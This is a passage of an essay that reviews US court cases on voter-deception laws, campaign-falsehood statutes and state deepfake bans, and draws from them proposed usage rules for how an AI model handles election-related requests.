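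Michigan prosecuted them under an older law against influencing voters by bribery, menace or "other corrupt means or device". In June 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court narrowed that broad phrase. When a case rests on speech alone, and the speech isn't in a category the First Amendment leaves unprotected, the phrase now covers only intentionally false speech about voting requirements or procedures, made to deter or influence a vote. The court sent the case back to a lower court to apply that test. A company could copy most of the court's wording into a usage policy, but it should explicitly include lies about the consequences of voting. Otherwise, reviewers will have to argue about whether a lie about debt collectors concerns a "procedure".

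In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. The message told Democrats to save their votes for November, implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

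Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. Juries don't give reasons for an acquittal, so it is unclear which argument worked. Private groups had also brought a civil case. In *Justice Department Files Statement of Interest Supporting Private Parties' Right to Bring*, Overton (2024) posted the department's announcement that it supported private plaintiffs' right to challenge robocalls under the Voting Rights Act.

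The FCC could fine Kramer without deciding whether "save your vote" was a lie, whereas New Hampshire's prosecutors had to persuade a jury that he had committed voter suppression. A company with a separate rule against fake voices can likewise enforce it without deciding whether the message was false. Without the fake voice, the message would be harder to classify. Kramer would have been engaging in ordinary advocacy if he had written under his own name that the primary was meaningless and Democrats should skip it. But telling them that if they voted in January they couldn't vote in November would have been a voting-procedure falsehood, no matter who said it.

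### A rule for an assistant

These cases suggest a rule along these lines: the assistant will not create, translate or adapt material that tells voters something false about when, where or how to vote, who may vote, whether their ballots will count, or what will happen to them because they voted. The rule applies only if some readers are likely to believe the falsehood.

The rule keeps two elements of the statutes, falsity and subject. Falsity includes misleading omissions, like the one in the text about the library polling station. The list of subjects is closed, so that reviewers know what it covers, but it includes false claims that people can vote as well as false claims that they can't. A non-citizen who believes a message telling her that she can vote may face prosecution or deportation, so a company has no reason to repeat the gap that Stras found in Minnesota's law.

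The rule drops the 60-day window. A legislature may want such a window to limit how much speech it restricts, but an assistant can't tell when a user will send a message. Also, in some states, a false registration deadline does harm well before election day.

The rule also applies whether or not the user knows the information is false or intends to mislead voters. Courts require proof of knowledge and intent because people shouldn't go to prison for a mistake. A refusal does the user very little harm, since nobody with an honest purpose wants voters to have the wrong date. Intent still matters for what happens next. An assistant should correct a mistaken user and carry on, while the company might suspend a user who keeps asking for the false version.

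For the same reason, the assistant doesn't need to wait for signs of a conspiracy or of harm. Mackey's conviction was overturned because prosecutors couldn't prove an agreement, but one person with an assistant can now produce what took several people in the War Room to work out. Stras objected that Minnesota's law did not require any listener to have acted on the falsehood, but when a user asks for a draft, no one has heard it yet. If the company waits until someone has heard it and acted on it, it will be too late to keep that person from missing the election.

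He also criticised Minnesota for letting courts stop speech before anyone had spoken. An AI model's refusal also comes in advance, but the user can still write the message herself and publish it. A court order would have threatened the Alliance with punishment for saying the same thing anywhere.

Disputes about eligibility need separate treatment. An assistant should help the Alliance write an op-ed arguing that the state constitution bars people on supervised release from voting. It should not write a text message telling those people they can't vote, because election officials will currently accept their ballots. If the message acknowledges that the state lets them vote and explains why the Alliance thinks the state is wrong, readers can still make their own decision. This rule is stricter than the appeals court would let Minnesota impose, but a private company is entitled to set it.

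The rule should also permit honest calls for abstention. Some people boycott elections on principle, and others think their party should skip a particular primary. OpenAI's formal policy forbids demobilisation without defining it, so reviewers could count both kinds of appeal as violations if they judged messages by their effect on turnout. They would then face the problem that Volokh illustrates with the lopsided poll.

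### Jokes, mistakes and people who need the false text

Mackey's defenders said that his images were jokes. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the trial, *United States v. Mackey*, complains that the jury instructions never mentioned satire, although the judge who handled an earlier motion had written that the jury must acquit if it found the images satirical. The comment argues that memes nearly always have something unserious about them, and that it "does indeed strain belief" that this one could have fooled American voters.

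About 5,000 people still texted the number. Some were surely curious or joking, so the figure doesn't show how many were fooled, but with that many texts it's hard to be sure that nobody was. The Second Circuit also mentioned that people might have shared such images because they believed them.

An assistant can't know the user's intent for certain, but it can judge how the image would look to someone who sees it on a phone without any context. A cartoon of voters casting ballots by shouting at a toaster is safe. Mackey's image looked like a campaign ad and included a working number, and neither feature added to the humor. The changes a user requests are also good evidence of intent. A satirist might ask for a more ridiculous voting method, while the War Room wanted a more believable one that only the other side would fall for.

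Honest mistakes are easier to deal with and presumably more common. Suppose a union volunteer asks an assistant to draft a reminder that the polls close at 8 p.m., when they actually close at 7. The assistant should look up the official hours, put 7 p.m. in the draft and tell her about the change. If it only refuses, she may write the reminder herself with the wrong time.

The assistant will sometimes be wrong about voting details because they can change on election day. A burst pipe can force a clerk to move a polling place that morning, and a court can extend voting hours that evening. A campaign that wants help telling its supporters about such a change has an urgent and accurate message, even though it contradicts what the assistant learned in training. The assistant should check the election office's current notices before calling the message false. If it can't reach them, it should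 ask the user for the official notice, especially before producing something for thousands of voters.

Election offices, journalists and researchers also have good reasons to ask for false statements. A county clerk may need to warn people about a hoax that gives a false voting date, and the warning will be clearer if it repeats the hoax's claim. The assistant can put the correct date first and make the false one hard to crop into a separate message. A researcher building a filter for hoax texts needs realistic examples, but these can be about an invented county or a past election. They would still be nearly as good for training the filter, and of little use for misleading anyone.

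With these substitutes, the company doesn't have to verify who is asking. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, but a hoaxer who receives five hundred texts about an imaginary county still has to rewrite them. Someone who insists on real place names, a future date and no labels should have to show why the work needs them, perhaps through a separate agreement with the company.

### The assistant's own answers

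A voter who gets the wrong polling address from an assistant is in the same position as one who receives a hoax. In February 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, published tests in which Meta's Llama 2 model generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Mackey went on trial for posting much the same falsehood. Newer models are far more capable than Llama 2, but even they can give last year's deadline if they answer from training data alone.

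Statutes about deceiving voters don't fit an AI assistant's mistakes about voting, because nobody intends them. Usage policies also tend not to cover these mistakes, because such policies govern what users do. A company could therefore ban users from spreading false polling hours while its own product gives them out. The company should require the assistant to be accurate on the voting subjects its policy covers, regardless of intent.

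The assistant should ask where the voter lives before it answers, because deadlines and ID rules differ between states, and polling hours sometimes differ between towns. It should get the answer from the election office's current page and link to it. If it can't find a current page, it should say so and give the office's phone number. Refusing to discuss elections at all would prevent wrong answers, but it would also turn away voters who need to find their polling place shortly before it closes.

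## Handling false claims about candidates and issues

Claims about candidates and issues are often harder to check than when the polls close, which an election office can confirm. They range from recorded votes, which anyone can look up, to accusations about motives, such as that a senator "sold out" her district, which are very hard to prove or disprove. US courts have mostly refused to let governments punish false claims about candidates and issues, although some other countries punish them. Only some of the courts' reasons also apply to a company deciding what its assistant will write.

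### A lie about a medal

The leading case arose outside a campaign. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new board member of a California water district, falsely told his first meeting that he was a retired marine and held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a 2005 law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down a law against lying about military medals, but they disagreed about why. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, said that government may generally restrict speech for its content only in a few long-established categories, such as fraud, defamation and incitement, and that false statements in general are not one of them. The Court had called lies worthless in earlier cases, but those lies had also done some legally recognised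 harm, such as damaging a reputation. Kennedy reasoned that if Congress could ban lies about medals, nothing would stop it from making lies about other subjects a crime.

Kennedy therefore applied the strictest test. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public think less of the medal. People had already ridiculed him online, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation. Kennedy added that a public database of medal winners would expose other impostors without sending anyone to prison.

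Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but used a weaker test, intermediate scrutiny, under which courts consider whether a law harms speech out of proportion to the good it does. In his concurrence, available on FindLaw, he wrote that lies about easily verifiable facts are less valuable than true statements, and that Congress could probably protect the medal with a narrower law. Other laws against lying have limits that this one lacked. Fraud laws, for example, typically require a victim who relied on the lie and lost something as a result. In 2013 Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

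Breyer was less confident that narrow laws would work in politics. He thought a political lie was more likely to change what people do, such as by winning votes, but that a prosecution could also change the result of an election. He mentioned, without endorsing it, a 1986 Michigan decision that upheld a ban on falsely claiming in campaign material to be the incumbent. That ban is about as narrow as a campaign-falsehood law can be, since people rarely disagree about who holds an office.

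The three dissenters would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act, but even they thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on history, science and other matters of public concern.

When the Supreme Court splits like this, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, which here would be Breyer's. The judge who refused to dismiss the charge against Douglass Mackey applied Breyer's test to the text-to-vote memes, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the trial. Courts reviewing bans on false campaign claims have mostly applied strict scrutiny instead.

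### Why campaign-falsehood laws failed

Between 2007 and 2023, five courts ruled against laws that punished false campaign statements. The first case began with a brochure by Marilou Rickert, a Green Party candidate for the Washington state senate in 2002. It said that her opponent, Tim Sheldon, had voted to close a facility for people with developmental disabilities. Sheldon won easily, but a state commission found the claim false and fined Rickert $1,000. In Rickert v. Public Disclosure Commission (2007), Washington's supreme court struck the law down by five votes to four. In the lead opinion, justices objected that the law let government officials decide what was true in a campaign. The law also punished false statements that harmed nobody's reputation, while exempting candidates' false statements about themselves.

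Rickert's claim was about a recorded vote, but officials in an Ohio case faced a harder question. The advocacy group Susan B. Anthony List accused Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Whether that was true depended partly on whether public subsidies for an insurance plan count as paying for everything the plan covers. A panel of Ohio's elections commission nevertheless found probable cause that the group had broken the law.

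In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law, partly because it covered trivial falsehoods, treating a lie about a candidate's shoe size like a lie about an important vote. The court also objected that the law applied to commercial intermediaries, such as the billboard owner whom Driehaus's lawyer had threatened.

A complaint could help a campaign even if it failed. In October 2014 a Massachusetts political committee sent brochures saying that Brian Mannal, a state representative, had "earned nearly $140,000 of our tax dollars to represent criminals" and was putting criminals above families. Two weeks before the election, Mannal sought criminal charges against Melissa Lucas, the committee's chair. He held a press conference and suggested that the brochures could put her "behind bars". The committee then held back a radio ad. Mannal won by 205 votes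 before any court had held a hearing.

The state's own lawyers later argued that the brochures contained only opinions, which the law didn't cover. In *Commonwealth vs. Melissa Lucas* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declined to end the case on that basis, because another candidate could then have used the same tactic. The court struck down the whole law, which dated from 1946, and wrote that it could easily become "a tool for subverting its own justification", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Law banning lies about political candidates is struck down*.

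Ohio's attorney general provided figures on how often such complaints succeeded. They appear in the Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014), which struck down a Minnesota ban on false claims about ballot measures. Ohio's commission found violations in 90 cases between 2001 and 2010. It dismissed 260 for lack of probable cause and 48 after a hearing. Another 112 ended because the person complaining withdrew or stopped pursuing them, typically after the election. So fewer than one in five of these 510 complaints led to a finding against the speaker. (Some of the abandoned ones may have been justified.)

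Minnesota's law applied only to people who knew their claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Eighth Circuit held that this didn't protect honest speakers enough, because anyone could still force them through the complaint process. In one case, supporters of a $25.6 million school bond complained about seventeen statements by its opponents. A judge dismissed fourteen at the outset, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process. One of those three was a claim that an architecture firm had tried to bribe the speaker with free World Series tickets.

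Judges call this fear of being investigated for lawful speech a "chilling effect", and it can last well beyond election day. In 2020 Josh Stein, North Carolina's attorney general, ran an ad saying that his challenger, Jim O'Neill, had "left 1,500 rape kits on a shelf". O'Neill's side complained that police departments, not district attorneys like him, were responsible for testing the kits. The state elections board recommended no charges, but a local prosecutor continued the investigation. Nearly 22 months after the complaint, her office told Stein's campaign that she planned to seek charges from a grand jury.

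In a preliminary ruling in *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit held that the 1931 law was probably unconstitutional, but did not strike it down. Read literally, the law could punish a true statement if the speaker had been reckless about whether it was true. It also covered attacks on candidates but not on businesspeople or celebrities, which suggested to the judges that politicians might be protecting themselves.

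The usual alternative to punishment is counter-speech, or answering a false claim with a true one. Minnesota's prosecutors argued that a reply can't effectively counter messages targeted at voters at the end of a campaign. The trial court added that a reply may go largely unheard when one side greatly outmatches the other. The Eighth Circuit answered that a legal case wouldn't finish in time either. That is a good reason to reject Minnesota's law, but it doesn't show that counter-speech works. Roberts (2013) wrote in *First Amendment and Falsehoods in Campaigns* that an earlier ruling in the Minnesota case, along with similar decisions, suggested that ballot campaigns have a constitutional right to lie blatantly, regardless of the effect on elections.

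The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) cite the Massachusetts, Ohio and North Carolina decisions in a brief against California in a federal appeal. The case concerns a state law that would make large platforms remove deceptive AI deepfakes of candidates.

### What defamation law still reaches

Candidates can still sue for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A candidate must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Someone who invents a story that a candidate embezzled from a charity could lose such a case, while someone who relied on a newspaper report that turned out to be wrong probably wouldn't.

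After Rickert, Washington's legislature rewrote its campaign law in 2009 to cover only statements that amount to defamation. Some states also allow criminal penalties. The Fourth Circuit noted that other appeals courts had upheld criminal defamation laws that were limited to knowing falsehoods and didn't single out candidates.

Defamation law leaves out much of what voters would call lying. Candidates don't defame anyone by inventing a military record for themselves. False claims about a ballot measure usually aren't defamatory either, because something like a sales tax has no reputation to damage. Opinions that can't be proved false are also exempt, which is why the state's lawyers in Massachusetts thought the brochures were legal. Fraud law doesn't fill these gaps, because it requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss, and it would be hard to show what one voter lost by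 believing a false claim about a tax.

Lawsuits are also slow. A candidate who wins damages two years later has still lost the election, and few local candidates can afford to sue. So a company can't leave every false claim to the courts.

### Which reasons apply to a company

A user whose assistant declines to write a sentence has much less to fear than Lucas did, because she faces no fine or prison term and can go elsewhere. Rivals can't complain about a draft they haven't seen, but they can report a campaign's account once an ad is out. A company should therefore dismiss complaints about opinions or trivial errors before it contacts the campaign, and it shouldn't announce an investigation before reaching a decision. In Ohio, a preliminary finding could hurt a candidate even if the commission later cleared her.

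An assistant can also act much earlier than a court. Minnesota couldn't settle a complaint before voters went to the polls, but an assistant can compare a claim with a voting record before the ad exists. It can then give the user the correct figure, which is a form of counter-speech.

Writing a lie is also different from tolerating one. A state that repeals its law against campaign falsehoods only stops punishing liars, whereas an assistant that drafts a false accusation helps to make it. A human speechwriter can refuse to write that a senator took a bribe when she knows he didn't, and few people would call that censorship. A company can reasonably want the same freedom to refuse.

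But an assistant may work for thousands of campaigns, far more than any speechwriter. Ohio's commission dealt with about fifty complaints a year, and the people accused could answer them. An assistant may review more political claims than that in a minute, without giving anyone a chance to respond. Human fact-checkers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one at once, whereas an assistant that wrongly believes a senator opposed a bill will make the same "correction" for every campaign that mentions her vote.

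These errors are also hard to see. Rickert knew that the state had fined her, and she could appeal. A user may never notice that an assistant has changed "voted to cut" to "voted to adjust". An assistant should therefore tell the user about any change it makes to a factual claim and link to the record it relied on, so that the user can object if the record is wrong or about a different bill.

A company may also not be a neutral judge. If a candidate wanted an ad accusing her opponent of doing favours for the company that built the assistant, the company would have an obvious interest in calling the accusation false. Even without such an interest, it may act like the billboard owner in Ohio, who had little to gain from one customer's message and more to lose from a legal threat. The easiest way for a company to avoid trouble is to refuse anything that might be contested, but that would mean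 refusing nearly everything in a campaign.

The courts' concerns about punishment and tactical complaints are mostly weaker when a company makes the decision, but their concern about letting one body decide what is true is stronger. A company should therefore refuse false claims about candidates only when they are clearly false.

### Sorting claims by type

A political draft usually mixes several kinds of claim, so an assistant should judge each claim separately. It can ask what evidence would show the claim to be false. The table applies this test to statements from the court cases.

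| Type of claim | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable and false | Sheldon voted to close a facility for people with developmental disabilities | Correct it; decline that line if the user insists on it |
| Disputed | Driehaus voted for taxpayer-funded abortion | Write it, and offer to include the reasoning or a source |
| Exaggerated | Mannal "chose convicted felons over the safety of our families" | Write it |
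| Opinion | Mannal is not the kind of person who should represent us | Write it |
| Prediction | A school district's building plan will take most construction decisions out of its hands | Write it as a forecast |

"Disputed" should mean that informed people disagree about the evidence or about how to describe it. A senator's recorded vote doesn't become disputed just because she denies it. Some claims combine types. In Stein's ad, the number of untested kits could be checked, but whether O'Neill had "left" them there depended on whose job it was to test them.

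An assistant will often find no evidence for or against a claim. Suppose a volunteer wants to quote something she heard a councillor say at a meeting with no published minutes. The assistant should cite her as the source of the quote and perhaps suggest that she find a second witness. Treating every unconfirmed claim as false would hurt local campaigns most, because newspapers and public records cover them least.

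Accusations of crimes or sexual misconduct need a higher standard of evidence because they can ruin an innocent person, and a reply rarely undoes all the damage. The assistant should ask for evidence before it states such an accusation as fact. This follows Breyer's approach of setting tighter limits where a lie is likely to cause specific harm.

### One attack ad

Suppose a volunteer wants a thirty-second radio ad against Dana Whitlock, an imaginary state senator who supported a sales tax. The volunteer writes in their notes that Whitlock voted for the tax three times, that it costs the average family $900 a year, and that she took a bribe from property developers who wanted the tax. The volunteer also writes that she cares more about developers than families, is bleeding the county dry, and will raise the tax again if she wins.

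The legislature's website shows that Whitlock voted for the tax twice and was absent for the third vote. The assistant should write "twice" and tell the volunteer why. If the volunteer replies that Whitlock also voted for it in committee, and the committee's record confirms this, the ad can say "three times". If the volunteer has no evidence but still wants "three times", the assistant should decline to write that and finish the rest of the ad.

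The $900 figure comes from a taxpayers' association. The state revenue department, which defines an average family differently, estimates $400. The assistant should attribute the $900 figure to the association and tell the volunteer about the lower estimate, so that it doesn't surprise them in a debate. The ad itself doesn't have to include the lower estimate.

Campaign-finance reports show that developers lawfully gave Whitlock's campaign $40,000, and there is no sign that she promised anything in return. The assistant should decline to call the money a bribe but offer the accurate figure. If prosecutors had charged her with bribery, the ad could report the charge without saying that she was guilty.

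The remaining lines need no changes. No record could settle whether Whitlock cares more about developers, and nobody will think that the county is literally bleeding. Her opponents are entitled to predict another tax rise, although they couldn't say that she had promised one unless she had. The finished ad might read:

> Dana Whitlock voted for the sales tax twice. The Taxpayers' Association says it costs the average family $900 a year. Developers gave her campaign $40,000. Whose side is she on? She is bleeding this county dry, and if she wins, she'll raise your taxes again.

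The ad is still harsh, and it still hints that the money influenced her votes. A campaign can fairly invite that inference, since listeners can weigh it and Whitlock can respond. Doing so would be less fair if the developers had opposed the tax, because the ad would then suggest a bargain that made no sense. The assistant should check which side the developers were on before putting the two facts together.

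### A broad clause or a narrow one

A policy could support this procedure with either a broad rule or a narrow one. Anthropic's ban on "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" is broad, and its general disinformation rule covers "deceptive or misleading information" about any person, event or law. Neither rule requires that the user know the information is false or that the error matter. A narrower rule would forbid only stating as fact a claim that the user knows is false and that a reliable record contradicts.

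The best argument for the broad version is that skilled deceivers seldom need to say anything false. An ad could say that Whitlock voted against money for a children's hospital but leave out that she voted for a larger grant the next day. A fact-check would find no false statement, yet most listeners would come away believing something false. A narrow clause would cover the volunteer who carelessly wrote "three times" but not the consultant who knew what to omit. A company also doesn't have to give liars the protection that the First Amendment requires of a state.

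One argument for the narrow version is that reviewers would often disagree about omissions, as they might over the op-ed that left out the grocery exemption. Whether an omission is misleading depends on what listeners already know and what they ought to care about, and reviewers will often judge this according to their own politics. Users can't predict these judgments. One reviewer's mistake does limited damage, but a model trained to apply a broad rule could impose the same view of fairness on every campaign that uses it.

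Correcting a claim largely solves the problem of applying a clause that depends on what the user knows. The volunteer may have been making an honest mistake until the assistant showed her Whitlock's voting record. If she has seen the record, can't dispute it and still asks for "three times", she is asking for a claim she has good reason to think is false. A user who refuses to look at the record should be treated the same way, as she would be under the "reckless" part of the actual-malice test.

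The narrow clause is the better basis for refusals and account penalties. The assistant can still point out misleading omissions. In the hospital example, it should mention the second vote and suggest a fairer line, then let the user decide. Some misleading ads will get through, but Whitlock can publicise her second vote the next morning. A voter who missed the election because of a false date has no such remedy, so the rule on voting procedures can be stricter and apply regardless of what the user knows.

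The narrow clause should also cover edited quotations that reverse the speaker's meaning. If Whitlock said "I would support this tax only if it exempted groceries", an ad that quotes her as saying "I would support this tax" misrepresents her position. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the full sentence, without deciding whether the tax is a good idea.

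## Judging fabricated media, impersonation and hidden sponsors

A reviewer can catch an edited quotation by reading the sentence it came from. Fabricated media are harder to catch because they imitate the source a reviewer would check. When a radio ad claims that Senator Whitlock called taxpayers "cattle", listeners know that the accusation comes from her opponents and can wait for proof. They take it as proven if the ad plays a fake recording of her saying it.

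Hiding the source of a message causes a similar problem. If a councillor gets three hundred letters from one consultant, even a careful reading won't tell her that they have the same source.

A rule against false claims would not cover the letters or the March ad in which a fake James Talarico read out his real posts, so a company needs separate rules for evidence and for sources. State laws against deepfakes are a useful guide to writing the rules for evidence, largely because courts have found so many problems with those laws.

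### California's two laws

California passed AB 2839 in September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. The law covered "materially deceptive" images, video and audio, meaning media digitally created or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It applied to fakes of candidates and officials that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of things like ballots and voting machines that were likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result.

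Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr. Reagan, sued to block the law. He had made a parody campaign ad in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. That October, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, later joined the case. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made the block permanent, but the order protects only the people and companies that sued.

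Mendez found that the law treated speech differently according to its subject, viewpoint and speaker. It applied only to speech about candidates and elections. A fake that made a candidate look corrupt could break the law, but one that showed her rescuing a child from a flood could not. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they added a label, and broadcasters had easier rules than ordinary users. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny.

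California argued that the fakes resembled defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, but Mendez disagreed. Unlike defamation law, AB 2839 also covered damage to "electoral prospects", and the damage only had to be likely. Unlike fraud law, it didn't require anyone to have relied on the lie. Only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, whereas almost anyone who received a deceptive video could sue under AB 2839, even over a repost.

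The law let satirists publish realistic fakes if they added a label saying the media had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The required lettering would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that such a label "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez said the law would then single out jokes for labelling while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled.

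He also found the law too vague, because nobody can reliably predict what will hurt a candidate. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please her supporters and anger everyone else. The state had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but at the hearing its lawyer wouldn't say whether the video broke the law. Eugene Volokh thought it was so obviously a parody that the law probably didn't cover it, according to The Washington Times (2024).

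Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, on different grounds. It required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the challengers argued the law violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Mendez relied on Section 230 and didn't decide the free-speech question. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom filed their 2026 brief in that appeal. If the Ninth Circuit also relies on Section 230, its decision will reveal little about whether a state may punish the person who made a deepfake.

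An AI company shouldn't assume that Section 230 protects it in the same way. The law covers content that somebody else provides, and a company whose model generated the fake video may count as one of its creators.

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 was even broader. It covered digitally made "advertisements" that would make a reasonable viewer believe someone had said or done something they hadn't. "Advertisement" meant almost any communication for or against a candidate or ballot question, and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a private message seen by one person.

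In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) blocked the law three days before its election-year restrictions were due to resume. One of the challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, whom she opposes. The image would appear to support Green but could easily cost him votes in a heavily Democratic state. The court noted that candidates would be unlikely to sue over fakes that helped them, so the law would mostly punish criticism.

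The Montana Legislature's narrower law, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), applies only around elections, exempts satire, and permits any deepfake that carries a prescribed label. It defines a deepfake partly by its maker's intent to damage a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise mislead voters. A third violation can lead to two years in prison.

In spring 2026, a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent Montana voters doctored photos of candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges. Three candidates complained. One of them, Jennifer Carlson, said the mailer was meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). The state's political practices commissioner dismissed the complaints on August 20, finding the mailers "humorous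 or outlandish" enough to be satire. The dismissal came four months after Carlson complained and one day before a federal court was due to hear Bartel's challenge to the state's anti-deepfakes law. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel's group and also represented Kohls in California, accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling (*Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*).

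Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, finding that Bartel had good reason to fear enforcement in the general election, according to Lutey (2026) in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. On September 16 she ordered the state not to enforce the law against Bartel and his committee while the case continues. She held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

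| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or intent | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in a result | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Intent to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter |
| Satire | Allowed with a label | No exemption | Exempt |
| Label on video | Often large enough to fill the screen | As large as the largest text, throughout | At least 4% of the picture's height, throughout |
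| Private lawsuits | Almost any recipient | People depicted, candidates, groups representing voters | Candidates and their parties |
| Ruling | Unconstitutional; order protects the challengers | Unconstitutional; state may not enforce it | Probably unconstitutional; order protects the challengers for now |

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes is still in force. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it because one challenger, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional. Six months later the same court applied strict scrutiny to Minnesota's ban on lies about voting, which is a bad sign for the deepfake law.

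### The states' case and the challengers'

The judges in all three cases agreed that states have a compelling interest in protecting elections. Mendez cited the fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger. California argued that its law covered only fakes that could pass for real records, and its expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. An expert for Hawaii added that deepfakes can lead people to dismiss real evidence. If a real recording caught Whitlock calling taxpayers "cattle", she could claim that AI made it.

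The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California, instead compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials or using someone's likeness without permission. Mendez gave the comparison little weight, partly because EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws.

The challengers replied that written lies also persuade people and spread quickly, and that states can already use defamation and privacy law. They also pointed to crowd-sourced fact-checking, such as the notes X users attach to misleading posts. Hawaii's own expert agreed that teaching people about deepfakes would make them harder to fool. His main reservation was the cost, but the court answered that a state may not restrict speech because doing so is cheaper.

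The challengers won partly because states have to prove that milder measures won't work. Nobody showed that a note under a post would reach enough voters in the last two days before an election. EPIC's comparison is also better than the ruling may make it look. A person whose voice a campaign clones has a reasonable complaint even if no votes change, so a rule against impersonation doesn't require predicting how voters will react.

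Legislatures have kept passing such laws anyway. Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2026) counted 20 states with laws against false images, video and audio of candidates. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, counted more broadly and found more than 30 states regulating AI in political ads by June 2026.

### Narrower laws that courts haven't tested

Three drafting faults recur in these laws. Legislators made a fake's legality depend on whether it might hurt a candidate, but such harm is hard to predict, and the test mostly affects critics. They gave some speakers easier rules than others. They also required labels that could crowd out the message. Montana's label, for example, must last at least eight seconds in a thirty-second radio ad.

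Montana also shows that a satire exemption doesn't protect satirists very well if they have to prove it applies. Bartel's committee qualified for the exemption, but only after an investigation that continued past the primary.

Mendez suggested several narrower laws but did not rule on any of them. A state could target fakes that actually intimidate voters, interfere with voting, or misstate when and where to vote. It could also allow only candidates who have suffered real harm to sue. His criticism of the satire label suggests another option, a short label on every realistic fake, funny or not. That might be fairer to satirists, but he also held that compulsory labels on political speech must survive strict scrutiny, so a court could still reject it.

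OpenAI supports a bill in Congress, S. 1213, that would ban knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated content about federal candidates. The word "knowingly" would protect people who share a fake by mistake. It may not be enough for the law to survive a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled for Xavier Alvarez even though he knew he was lying about his medal.

A company can avoid the worst of these faults by leaving harm out of its rule. An assistant then only has to determine whether Trump endorsed Green and whether people would think the image was real, not whether a fake endorsement would help or hurt Green.

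### Would people take it for a record?

The "reasonable person" part of California's definition is worth copying. An assistant should ask whether an ordinary viewer, seeing the image or clip on its own, would think it records a real event. If so, and the event didn't happen, the assistant should offer another way to make the point.

Suppose a user wants a photo of Whitlock drinking champagne on a developer's yacht. If she was never there, a realistic photo would be false evidence of a friendship that voters might care about. A cartoon of the same scene expresses the user's opinion of her without looking like a record of a real event.

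The test should cover flattering fakes too. If forty people came to Whitlock's rally, the AI shouldn't make her campaign a realistic photo of a crowd of ten thousand. But it can make a picture of a handshake or sunrise as the background to a slogan, since viewers don't take those as evidence of anything in particular.

Fake footage also fails this test when the words are real. For the March ad, an assistant could have put Talarico's posts on the screen and had a narrator read them. The committee could have made every argument it wanted, and viewers would have known what they were looking at.

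### Parody and consent

A parody is acceptable if viewers can tell that it is one. They would recognize a video of Whitlock eating the county's budget with a fork as parody, so it needs no label. But a clone of her voice calmly promising to tax groceries needs one, even if the user finds it hilarious, because a politician might well say that.

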